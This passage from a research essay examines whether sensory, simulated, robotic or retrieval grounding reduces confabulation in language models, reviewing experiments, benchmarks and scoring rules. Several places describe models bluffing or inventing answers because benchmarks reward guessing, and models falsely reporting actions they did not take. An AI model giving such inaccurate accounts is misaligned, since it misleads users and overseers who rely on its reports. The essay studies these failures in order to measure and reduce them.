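LLaMA2 improved the most, by 7.1 percentage points, and passed LLaMA2-chat, which Meta had tuned with over a million human annotations. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA already trained on 125,000 chatbot conversations, fell the most, by 11.2 points. After full tuning, Vicuna and LLaMA had the same MC2 score and were within 0.2 points of each other on two other versions of TruthfulQA. The new training seems to have erased whatever Vicuna had gained from the conversations, which suggests the scores depend mostly on which example answers a model learned from last.

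A control experiment also suggests that most of the improvement came from the text. Tu and colleagues repeated the training with the same instructions and answers but without the pictures, and the models improved nearly as much. The pictures added 2.5 points on average, across three models and a mix of truthfulness and ethics tests. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, 2.5 points would be about 20 questions. Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the quality of the instructions. Detailed descriptions and reasoning examples raised TruthfulQA scores more than conversations did, which also suggests that the text mattered.

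Another of their results makes it unlikely that LLaMA2 became more truthful by learning to see. They tested the finished VLMs on POPE, which asks yes/no questions about objects in pictures. The lightly tuned LLaMA2, which had the largest gain on TruthfulQA, scored between 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

TruthfulQA is also a poor test of confabulation. Common misconceptions appear many times in the training text, so a model that repeats one is making an ordinary error, not inventing something. MC2 compares only the listed answers, so a model could score 100% and still invent a person's birthday when asked, rather than admit that it doesn't know.

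Later work with better VLMs found no effect on TruthfulQA scores. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) concentrates training on the material for which the image is most informative, to make VLMs rely more on the images. One model's score went from 45.86% to 46.01%, and another's went from 46.53% to 46.42%.

### Images or video from the start

Eighty thousand examples may be too few, and come too late, to change what a finished language model has learned, so some researchers have trained models from scratch on text and images together.

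Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, made the most careful comparison. They trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. For each size, they trained a second model on the same data in the same order, but replaced each piece of each image with the same blank token. Both models in each pair were trained on the same captions with the same amount of computation, so they differed only in whether they received the image content.

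The twins predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Their penalties for wrong predictions differed by 0.006% on average and 0.13% at most. Their average scores across 15 language tests were also close. In the largest model, pictures helped with coding, general understanding and common sense. Wu and colleagues don't list knowledge among the improved categories, although two of their tests, TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, consist of factual questions.

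Training on pictures did help with questions about space, even though these were also in plain text. The largest model averaged 44.3% on them when trained with pictures and 39.9% when trained without. The gains were most consistent on questions about keeping track of where things are, following routes and planning how to rearrange objects. On questions about physical common sense, the average advantage over the course of training was close to zero.

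In Blocksworld, one of the planning tests, the model must list moves that stack blocks into a given arrangement. The largest model solved 27.6% of the problems when trained with pictures and 21.0% when trained without them. But 882 of the picture-trained model's failed plans included a move that was impossible at that point, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, compared with 427 for the model trained without pictures. That model's failures were more often legal plans that didn't reach the goal, usually because they were too short. So a model can get better at spatial planning without proposing fewer physically impossible moves. This doesn't show that pictures made the model worse at recognising such moves, because a model that attempts more moves has more chances to break a rule.

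An earlier paper from the same group, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), reported similar results when it kept the text fixed and varied the amount of multimodal data. Average language scores stayed level while spatial reasoning improved, more so in larger models.

Neither paper tests sensory prediction, because the models received images but predicted only text. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues, including LeCun as a senior author, trained models to predict video. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The second model predicted the next word in the text and removed noise from compressed video frames, much as a video generator does.

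They measured language ability by perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the real tokens of a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Adding video had little effect on language ability, lowering perplexity slightly on text similar to the training data and raising it slightly on a less familiar collection. Adding captioned images raised perplexity on both, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the unusual style of captions.

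Perplexity is too coarse to show whether a model invents fewer facts, though. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is an obscure birthday, and training on video taught a model to predict each of these with certainty instead of giving the right date a probability of 1 in 365. The average penalty per token would fall by ln(365)/10,000, or 0.0006, and perplexity by about 0.06%. In either paper, a change that small would have been indistinguishable from chance.

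The video model's design may also have limited how much video training could affect its words. By default, Tong and colleagues use separate feed-forward layers for text and for images, because this improved results on both. Feed-forward layers do much of a transformer's processing, and research on language models suggests that they are crucial for recalling facts. Video training can't change the text-only layers, so it can influence the model's words only through the parts that text and video share.

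Adding general video to training clearly improved a model's predictions of what a robot would see after a given movement, and worked better than adding the same amount of specialised navigation data. This gives some support to the modest claim, but the task tested predicted video frames and did not test whether the model's statements were true.

### The same fact from a name and from a picture

Seeing something and knowing facts about it are separate abilities, and vision-language models (VLMs) often fail to connect them. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven VLMs questions about things like foods and landmarks. Each question had two versions, one that named the thing, such as Stonehenge, and one that referred only to a picture of it. They kept a question only if the model could identify the picture and answer correctly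 when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions the model could answer from a meaningless image, since these could be guessed from the wording.

The models answered 84.7% of the questions correctly from the name and 42.1% from the picture. The gap was larger in simple arithmetic with a handwritten digit. The models got 98.7% right when the question gave the digit as text and 31.3% when it referred to "the digit in the image", although they could read the digit when asked. In both cases they had the knowledge they needed, but often couldn't use it when they started from an image.

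Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found out why in *Too Late to Recall*. They compared each of 14 VLMs with the language model it was built from or, if it had learned from images from the start, with itself given only text. They discarded questions where the VLM misidentified the picture. The table gives some of the results on 1,000 questions per model, with and without instructions to reason step by step.

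| VLM | From the name | From the picture | From the name, step by step | From the picture, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Eleven of the 14 VLMs did worse with the picture than with the name. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers. When a question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers retrieve facts about the glacier, such as its being in Argentina. When the input is a photo, the weaker VLMs don't identify the glacier until the middle layers, which come after the layers that would have retrieved the country.

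To test this explanation, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that three LLaVA models had got wrong but their original language models had got right. They copied the output of the early feed-forward layers from the language model's run into the VLM's. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers, compared with 16% when they inserted it at random positions, so the timing explains only part of the gap. Reasoning step by step helps most models, probably for the same reason. Once a model has written down the glacier's name, the early layers can process it as text.

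Models that learned from images from the start, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, lost little or nothing, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-VL, which had extensive training on images. Better training can evidently fix the connection between pictures and facts. But this only gives a VLM access to facts its language model had already learned, so it doesn't supply any birthdays the language model never learned.

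Two other comparisons of language models before and after visual training support this. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) tested seven matched pairs of models on text-only questions that depend on knowing what category something belongs to. Some of the VLMs did better than their language models, most clearly Qwen2.5-VL, but the paper attributes this to better use of the knowledge rather than to much change in the knowledge itself. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) studies VLMs that do better on a task when it is presented as an image than as text. It concludes that they fail to use their visual representations for text, so models may not use even helpful visual knowledge when they answer written questions.

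None of these scores distinguishes a wrong answer from an invented one, or gives a model credit for declining to answer. Ashok and colleagues tested whether a VLM's internal activity shows when it can't connect a picture to information it has learned. Probes trained on the activity of a small LLaVA model identified unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy. As with the world models, using this signal required an extra component, so the researchers used probes to decide which questions the model should answer. On an unfamiliar set of questions about pictures, the model answered 66.6% of them and got 39.2% of those wrong. When the researchers based the decision on the probability of the model's own answer instead, it answered 58.0% and got 42.1% of those wrong.

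### Learning from simulated housework

A language model can also learn from a simulator instead of images. *Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) used the household simulator VirtualHome as its "world model". People programmed this simulator, so it is not a network that learned to predict. A search program tried actions in it until it found plans that achieved goals such as setting a table. Other simulated characters wandered around and moved things at random while the program recorded where every object went.

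The researchers turned these records into written exercises. A model had to write a plan for a chore, name the activity that a plan describes, count the objects in a place, or list the rooms an apple had passed through. They trained four language models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these exercises. They limited how far the most important weights could change, to preserve what the models had already learned.

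The models improved by an average of 64% on 18 tasks. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, rose from 30% to 67% on counting questions. Its score for tracking objects from room to room rose from 34 to 99, where 100 is a perfect match, while the much larger ChatGPT of the time scored 60. GPT-J also improved on some existing tests that the researchers hadn't written, so it had learned more than details specific to the simulator.

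This supports a version of the modest claim, since a model that can keep track of an apple will make fewer false statements about where it is. But the models never received or predicted images. They learned about objects and rooms from simulator-generated text, which is evidence that this kind of knowledge doesn't have to come from images.

Xiang and colleagues tested their models on household tasks, reasoning about short stories and general language ability. None of these tests measures how truthful the models are about obscure facts or how often they decline to answer. The closest measure is perplexity on ordinary text, which got slightly worse in all four models, rising from 3.44 to 3.54 for GPT-J.

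### What robot training does to a model's answers

Training on real robot movements has a much larger effect on what a model says, and the effect is usually bad. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the VLM Qwen3-VL to control a robot, and its score on the POPE test fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

The model had probably stopped producing answers that the scoring program could recognise as yes or no. A model that always answered yes would still get 50%, as would one that answered at random. To get nearly everything wrong, a model would have to know the right answers and give the opposite. The score is therefore not evidence that the model often invented objects.

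The decline happens because robot training rewards only accurate movements, and nothing in the objective preserves the model's language as its weights change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Yu and colleagues trained a model on equal parts robot data and general questions about pictures, but this didn't prevent the decline either.

The paper's solution uses two copies of the VLM. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot while drawing on the frozen copy's internal activity. With Qwen2.5-VL, this raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. The frozen copy's weights never change, so it can still answer questions as well as before, but the robot training can't make its answers more truthful.

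In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) largely avoided forgetting in a single model, VLM2VLA. They rewrote robot movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, and trained the model with LoRA. It kept over 85% of the original VLM's performance on questions about images. The table compares several robot models on MMStar (multiple-choice questions), TextVQA (reading text in pictures) and RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes).

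| Model | MMStar | TextVQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (original VLM) | 46.3 | 68.9 | 50.6 |
| VLM2VLA | 48.0 | 64.9 | 43.3 |
| Prismatic (original VLM) | 38.8 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MolmoAct | 1.2 | 57.5 | 8.6 |
| π0.5 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

OpenVLA, built from Prismatic, scored zero on ten of the twelve tests in the full comparison. MolmoAct and π0.5 were also trained on general data, and their results were mixed. MolmoAct reads text in pictures well but scores close to zero on MMStar, which is worse than guessing, so that score is probably due partly to answers in the wrong format.

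Most of VLM2VLA's advantage seems to come from LoRA. When Hancock and colleagues replaced the digits in the movements with rarely used tokens and trained the model in the same way, it kept about as much of its ability to answer questions as VLM2VLA did. But it was worse at using that ability on the robot. It succeeded 30% of the time when told to pick up the item above a picture of the Pokémon character Ash Ketchum, compared with 60% for the version with movements in plain text.

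VLM2VLA is the best case for action training here, but it still scored lower than the original VLM on nine of the twelve tests. None of the tests measures truthfulness without images, but the results give no sign that learning to move a robot arm makes a model's answers more accurate.

When a model forgets only some of what it knew, what it keeps depends on what the robot data contains. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) tested this with boards showing colours, shapes, signs and symbols. Prismatic had to say whether a particular board was there and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. OpenVLA had to place a carrot on the board named in the instruction. The researchers kept this movement easy so that most failures would come from not recognising the board.

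| What the boards show | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |

Colour helps a robot find the right object, and robot instructions often mention it. Traffic signs and weather icons rarely appear on kitchen counters. If each of the three positions holds a board, choosing at random would succeed a third of the time, so OpenVLA may have lost the ability to recognise these signs entirely. The comparison isn't exact, because one model answered in words and the other by moving.

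Kachaev and colleagues then trained OpenVLA further while keeping its internal representation of images close to that of a separate, frozen vision model. Success rose to 82% for colours and 48% for shapes, but fell from 29% to 28% for traffic signs and from 32% to 27% for weather icons. Again, the model improved at what its training data covered. If training on the physical world made models more truthful in general, the model should have kept more of its knowledge of traffic signs.

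### A fair test

Wu and colleagues controlled for text and computation but didn't have their models predict images. Tong and colleagues had their models predict video, but trained them on twice as much data as the text-only model and scored language by perplexity. A fair test would control for text and computation, have models predict images or video, and ask questions that reveal confabulation.

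It needs four models of the same size that learn from the same text in the same order. Between the texts, each one processes the same number of video tokens:

- **Blank:** every frame consists of identical, empty tokens, as in Wu and colleagues' control.
- **Watching:** the model receives real video but only has to predict text.
- **Predicting:** the model also has to predict the coming frames.
- **Shuffled:** the model has to predict frames too, but those of each clip are in random order.

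Shuffling preserves what things look like but removes most of the information about how they move. If shuffled video works as well as ordinary video, the model can't have benefited from learning how one state leads to the next. The videos should have no sound, captions or readable signs, which would supply extra text. Each of the four models should use the same feed-forward layers for text and video, so that what it learns from one can affect the other.

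The obscure facts should be invented. Researchers could add biographies of 30,000 fictional people to the training text, giving 10,000 of their birthdays a hundred times, 10,000 once and 10,000 never. "I don't know" is the only justified answer for the last group, so any date is a confabulation. The physical questions should be in plain text and include some that can't be answered, such as which side of a screen a hidden ball will come out from.

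All four models would then go through the same second stage of training, with the same examples of when to answer "I don't know". Without this stage, hardly any model would abstain. The researchers should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 birthdays right, but the first invents 800 and abstains on 100, while the second invents 200 and abstains on 700. Their accuracy is the same, but the first confabulates four times as often.

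Sensory prediction might reduce invented birthdays by improving how a model represents its own uncertainty. Video is full of events that nobody could predict, so a model that learns from it may get better at representing uncertainty, and this might carry over to words. The theory of Kalai and colleagues gives no reason to expect fewer invented birthdays before the second stage, because video doesn't change how many birthdays appear only once in the text. But a model that better represents what it doesn't know could be easier to teach to abstain.

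| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Predicting beats the other three on physical questions, but all four invent equally many birthdays | The modest claim is right and the strong claim is wrong |
| Predicting and shuffled do equally well on physical questions, and better than blank | Knowing what things look like helps, but knowing how they move adds nothing |
| Watching does as well as predicting | The benefit comes from receiving video, not from having to predict it |
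| Predicting invents fewer birthdays than the other three and still gives the ones it saw a hundred times | The strong claim is right, at least for this kind of fact |
| Predicting abstains more often on all birthdays, including those it saw a hundred times | The model is more reluctant to answer but no better at recognising what it doesn't know |
| All four do equally well on everything | Neither claim holds for models of this size and this amount of video |

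The differences could be small, so the test needs many questions. If two models each answer 1,000 questions and get about half of them wrong, chance alone can produce a gap of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, that gap shrinks to about 1.4 points. Chance also affects training, so the researchers would have to train each model several times.

Such a test would also need models of several sizes, because a test that used only small models could miss a benefit that appears in larger ones. In the experiments with images, the advantage on spatial questions was about 1.2 points in two of the middle-sized models and 4.4 points in the largest, which had 3 billion active parameters.

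## Which kinds of grounding bear on truthfulness?

Comparing models trained with and without video would test only one kind of grounding. People who complain that a chatbot lacks grounding may want it to have a camera, a search engine or a habit of citing sources. At least six arrangements either go by that name or aim at the same problem:

- **Sensory training:** the model learned from images, video or robot data.
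- **Present input:** the model receives a current image, reading or document while it answers.
- **Checking in use:** the system tests a claim against the world before relying on it, for example by taking another picture.
- **Sourcing:** the system ties a claim to a document that supports it.
- **Rewarded abstention:** training or grading makes "I don't know" pay better than a bad guess.
- **Matched self-reports:** something ties the model's statements about itself to what it did or computed.

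To stop a confabulation, a setup must compare the claim with what it describes and change the output when the two don't match.

The table applies this to two errors. In one, the robot's software still reports that the bottle is there after someone has taken it away. In the other, a chatbot invents a date for Adam Kalai's birthday.

| | "The bottle is in front of the robot" | "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" |
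|---|---|---|
| Sensory training | Misses it, because training ended before anyone took the bottle | Misses it, because nothing about how things look or move gives the date |
| Present input | Can catch it, if the model uses the image of the empty table | Misses it, unless the input contains the date |
| Checking in use | Catches it, if the robot looks again and stops when the bottle is missing | Can't observe a past event, so needs a record of it |
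| Sourcing | May confirm the error, if the source is an old list of objects | Catches it, if a reliable page gives the date |
| Rewarded abstention | Catches it only if the model is unsure | Catches it if the model is unsure, which it should be |
| Matched self-reports | Misses it, but would catch "I checked the table" | Misses it, but would catch "I looked it up" |

Sensory training does compare the model's predictions with the world, adjusting its weights according to the mismatch between each predicted frame and the real one. But these comparisons end with training, before the model makes its claim about the bottle. Sensory training can still help indirectly, since a better encoder makes an empty table easier to recognise.

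### A sentence has to be about something before it can be false

Philosophers who write about grounding usually ask the more basic question of how a word or an internal state comes to be about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend Harnad's question about symbols to language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers). If a model has trained only on text, is anything in its vectors about dogs, or only about the word "dog" and the words around it?

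Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five meanings of "grounding". A representation has referential grounding if it connects to the thing itself, such as an actual dog. It has sensorimotor grounding if it connects to the system's representations of sights, sounds and movements, and relational grounding if it connects to other words. Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other, and epistemic grounding links an expression to a store of knowledge. They argue that only referential grounding explains how a representation can be about something in the world, because the other four connect one representation to another. For example, linking the word "dog" to a mental picture of a dog doesn't explain what makes it a picture of a dog.

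Their main thought experiment is the most extreme case of sensory prediction. Brain implants called sensorigraphs record everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network called the S-model trains on these recordings by predicting the next few seconds from what came before. It learns to continue anyone's stream of experience so well that nobody can tell the result from a real recording.

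The S-model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as a system can have. But it would learn the same way a language model does, by predicting the next item in records of other people's interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this alone doesn't give it referential grounding. They accept that its data would contain far more information about the structure of the world than text does, and that this would probably make it more capable.

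The S-model would also have trouble with birthdays. If one of the wearers had been at Adam Kalai's party, the recordings might include the date. Otherwise, when someone in a scene asks when his birthday is, the most realistic continuation is whatever people tend to do when asked. Some people bluff, so a perfect predictor of human experience would reproduce the bluffing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution or learning must have selected the state for carrying that information. They think text can satisfy the first condition, because people write about a world they have encountered. Most people, for example, know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Training can satisfy the second condition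 when human raters reward a chatbot for true answers, because success then depends on how the world is. On this view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things.

This doesn't mean that the words are true, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that accuracy is irrelevant to their argument. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed predator, and the alarm is still about predators. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), a reply from the same year, raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Referential grounding bears on truthfulness by making error possible, since a noise that isn't about the bottle can't be wrong about it.

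Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a chatbot only borrows its raters' connection to the world. Real flies shaped the frog's fly detector over many generations, because frogs whose detectors responded to shadows went hungry, whereas the raters who shape a chatbot respond to sentences. Cojocariu's larger claim, that only living organisms achieve grounding, is hard to test, but the point about raters doesn't depend on it. Raters who don't know Adam Kalai's birthday can't tell a wrong date from the right one. If they prefer definite answers, training meant to tie the model to the facts will teach it to make up answers.

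Robots seem to get closer to the frog's situation. After the final version of their paper came out in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed to VLAs as an interesting new case, because training selects some of their internal states for helping to bring about a particular result in the world. That description fits a robot that learns by trial and error better than one that learns by imitation, like the arm that closed on empty air in LIBERO-PRO. Imitation training rewards a movement for resembling the demonstrator's, whether or not the bottle ends up in the gripper.

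### Knowing how a nail would look

Sensorimotor grounding is easier to test than reference. When people read "He hammered the nail into the wall" and then see a picture of a nail, they tend to be quicker to confirm that the sentence mentioned it if the pictured nail is horizontal. If the sentence ends in "floor" instead, they tend to be quicker when the nail is vertical. Neither sentence gives the nail's angle, so many psychologists conclude that readers simulate the scene.

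Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted this test for ImageBind, a model that places text, images, sounds and three other kinds of data in one shared space. They compared the vector for each sentence, $S_i$, with the vector for each picture or sound, $I_j$:

$$\text{similarity}_{ij} = \cos(S_i, I_j)$$

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. If the model captures what a sentence implies, the sentence should be closer to the matching picture than to the other one.

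ImageBind passed the tests for shape and colour. For example, it placed a sentence about an eagle in the sky closer to a picture of an eagle with spread wings than to one with folded wings. It failed for orientation, apparent size and loudness, so it didn't reliably match sentences like the one about the nail to pictures showing the correct orientation. Some of the tests were small, with 12 sets of sentences and pictures for colour and 24 for orientation, so they could have missed a weak effect.

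In later experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the models' sensitivity to these features didn't fully explain people's responses in the same task. They also found that ViLT, which processes text and images together, was better at predicting people's responses to shape than CLIP, which encodes them separately, even though CLIP was trained on far more data. How a model combines words and images may therefore matter as much as how many images it was trained on.

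These tests don't measure truthfulness. A model that passed all of them could correctly predict how a nail looks when someone hammers it into a floor and still be wrong about whether a nail is present. Good predictions can even make confabulation worse, because a model that predicts a frisbee near a dog is more likely to report one when there is none. It is also unclear how much people depend on such simulations, which Jones and colleagues note could be a by-product of understanding a sentence rather than part of it.

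### Observation against a notice board

To find out whether a model uses its present input, researchers need to know exactly what the input contains. Liu and colleagues designed HalluWorld, released in May 2026, to meet this requirement. Besides the grid worlds, it includes chess positions and records of software work in a Linux terminal. Perception questions are about the current view, memory questions about something earlier, and causal questions about what an action would cause. Uncertainty questions can't be answered from the available information, so the right response is "can't determine". The table gives error rates for two models, both with extended reasoning.

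| | Perception | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, grid worlds | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, grid worlds | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 9.5% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 39.4% |

The models had opposite weaknesses in the two settings. In the grid worlds, both nearly always recognised that a question had no answer, but they often failed to predict how fire or water would spread. In the terminal, where the input runs to tens of thousands of characters, they gave definite answers to 23% and 39% of the unanswerable questions. A long log probably contains many details that look like an answer.

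The terminal errors are also closer to confabulation, because a model that answers an unanswerable question has no adequate basis for its answer, whereas one that miscalculates where the water will be has at least worked from the rules of the game. The terminal figures are less certain, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and rated how answerable they were.

Some grid worlds in HalluWorld also contain notice boards and signposts that are wrong or out of date. When these conflict with the model's own observations, the benchmark counts the observations as correct. Even strong models partly followed a signpost that contradicted what was in view. In a level where objects drift down a river, models repeated the positions on an old notice instead of working out the current ones from the number of steps that had passed.

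Accurate notices could also increase errors. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning was wrong 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice and 28.4% of the time without one. In chess, Liu and colleagues showed models the correct board along with a one-line record of the position that had two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's overall error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%.

This suggests a risk for robots that work from a written list of objects. If the list still mentions the bottle, a second source of information could make the robot's software more likely to report it, even when the table in view is empty.

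In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared having models answer questions while steering through the grid world with giving them a finished record of the same route. Navigating often reduced reasoning models' errors, by as much as 13.2%, especially on causal and uncertainty questions, but it could increase errors on memory questions and long tasks. The models may have benefited from finding out what their actions led to, or having to choose each move may have made them process the observations more thoroughly. The observations were text, so the benefit didn't require visual input.

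Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for feedback. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer perception errors in the grid worlds, but its error rate on causal questions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning for longer gives the model more chances to invent intermediate states.

Checking works best when a program has complete access to what the claim is about, most clearly in mathematical proofs. Communications of the ACM describes LeanDojo, a toolkit from Anandkumar's group that verifies every proof step a language model proposes. A false step fails the check however plausible it looks. No program can check as reliably whether a bottle is on a table, because someone or something has to look, and cameras can be blocked or dirty.

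### Looking it up

Nobody can observe Adam Kalai's birth now, but a web page may give the date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and adds them to the question before the model answers. If the documents contain the fact, the model can read it instead of having to remember it, and the statistical argument about facts that appear only once in the training data no longer applies.

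Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination, but they argue that it isn't a complete solution. If the search finds nothing useful, a system graded only on correct answers still scores better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. Search also doesn't help with errors like miscounting the letters in a word, since the model already has all the information it needs.

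A third problem is that a citation may not support the sentence it follows. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked the answers of four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In a 2024 Stanford study, specialised legal research tools with access to real case law still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. These systems are too old to indicate current error rates, but they show that a system can add a link without checking the claim. Readers can use the link to check the claim themselves, but for the system to catch its own error, something has to compare the sentence with the page and remove the sentence if the page doesn't support it.

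A model that relies on a source also repeats the source's errors. If a page gives the wrong birthday, a model that repeats it makes an ordinary error rather than a confabulation. The user still gets the wrong date, but can trace it to the page.

When no document has the answer, the system should decline to give one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests this with a scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer, takes away four for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. A system that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

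$$p - 4(1-p)$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. The systems aren't told about the penalty, so the test measures how cautious they are by default.

### Making "I don't know" pay

Most tests give less credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fairly good answer that contains hallucinations.

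Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four right by luck. The first scores 60 and the second 64, so a developer who relies on this test will prefer the model that gave 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

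$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three) and 90% means nine. Someone guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Without a penalty, guessing still pays slightly, but with a penalty of one point it loses 0.99 points on average.

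They want this rule added to established benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Otherwise, scores will depend on how well each model's tendency to guess happens to match the hidden penalty.

Some newer benchmarks do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks factual questions and calculates

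$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ incorrect, $p$ partially correct and $a$ abstentions. It therefore takes away as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct.

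We can calculate from these published figures how often two of the leading models answered wrongly. The last column shows their scores if four points were deducted for each wrong answer, as in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Score with a penalty of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 40 |

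Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of all the models, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. When Claude Fable 5.1 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. Both models accept images, so having image input doesn't explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from how their developers trained them to handle questions they might get wrong.

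A low hallucination rate can also hide a lack of knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, which means it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric language model, uses a similar measure:

$$\text{non-hallucination rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{not attempted}}$$

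A model that never answers scores 100%, so the report pairs this measure with others that reward correct answers. The report also uses HalluScore, a test in which 266 of the 621 questions have a false or unanswerable premise. A model that abstains when it lacks a fact can still fail these questions, because it must also detect the problem with the premise.

Even with better scoring, a model rewarded for abstaining will still report the bottle if it is confidently wrong. During training, a grader compares its answer with the truth, but in use the model has only its own confidence to go on. The second stage of training can make this confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

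### Measuring doubt from outside

An engineer can also estimate a model's confidence without relying on what it says about itself. Semantic entropy, the 2024 measure behind the Oxford confabulation detector, puts answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", in one group. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the sampled answers, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

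DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers. If all three dates had been the same, the entropy would have been zero. When the entropy is high, a system could replace the answer with "I don't know".

Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so in 2024 Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity while it produces a single answer. The warning signals in world models and the probes that Ashok and colleagues used on a VLM work in a similar way.

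All these methods miss consistent errors. If a VLM wrongly reports the bottle in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero. They are more useful for birthdays, since a model that never learned the date will probably give different answers across samples.

### "I checked the table"

Statements about a model's own actions should be the easiest to verify. A program can search a robot's log and block the sentence "I checked the table" if the log shows no inspection. The same check works for a chatbot that says it searched the web. It requires only access to the log, not a more capable model.

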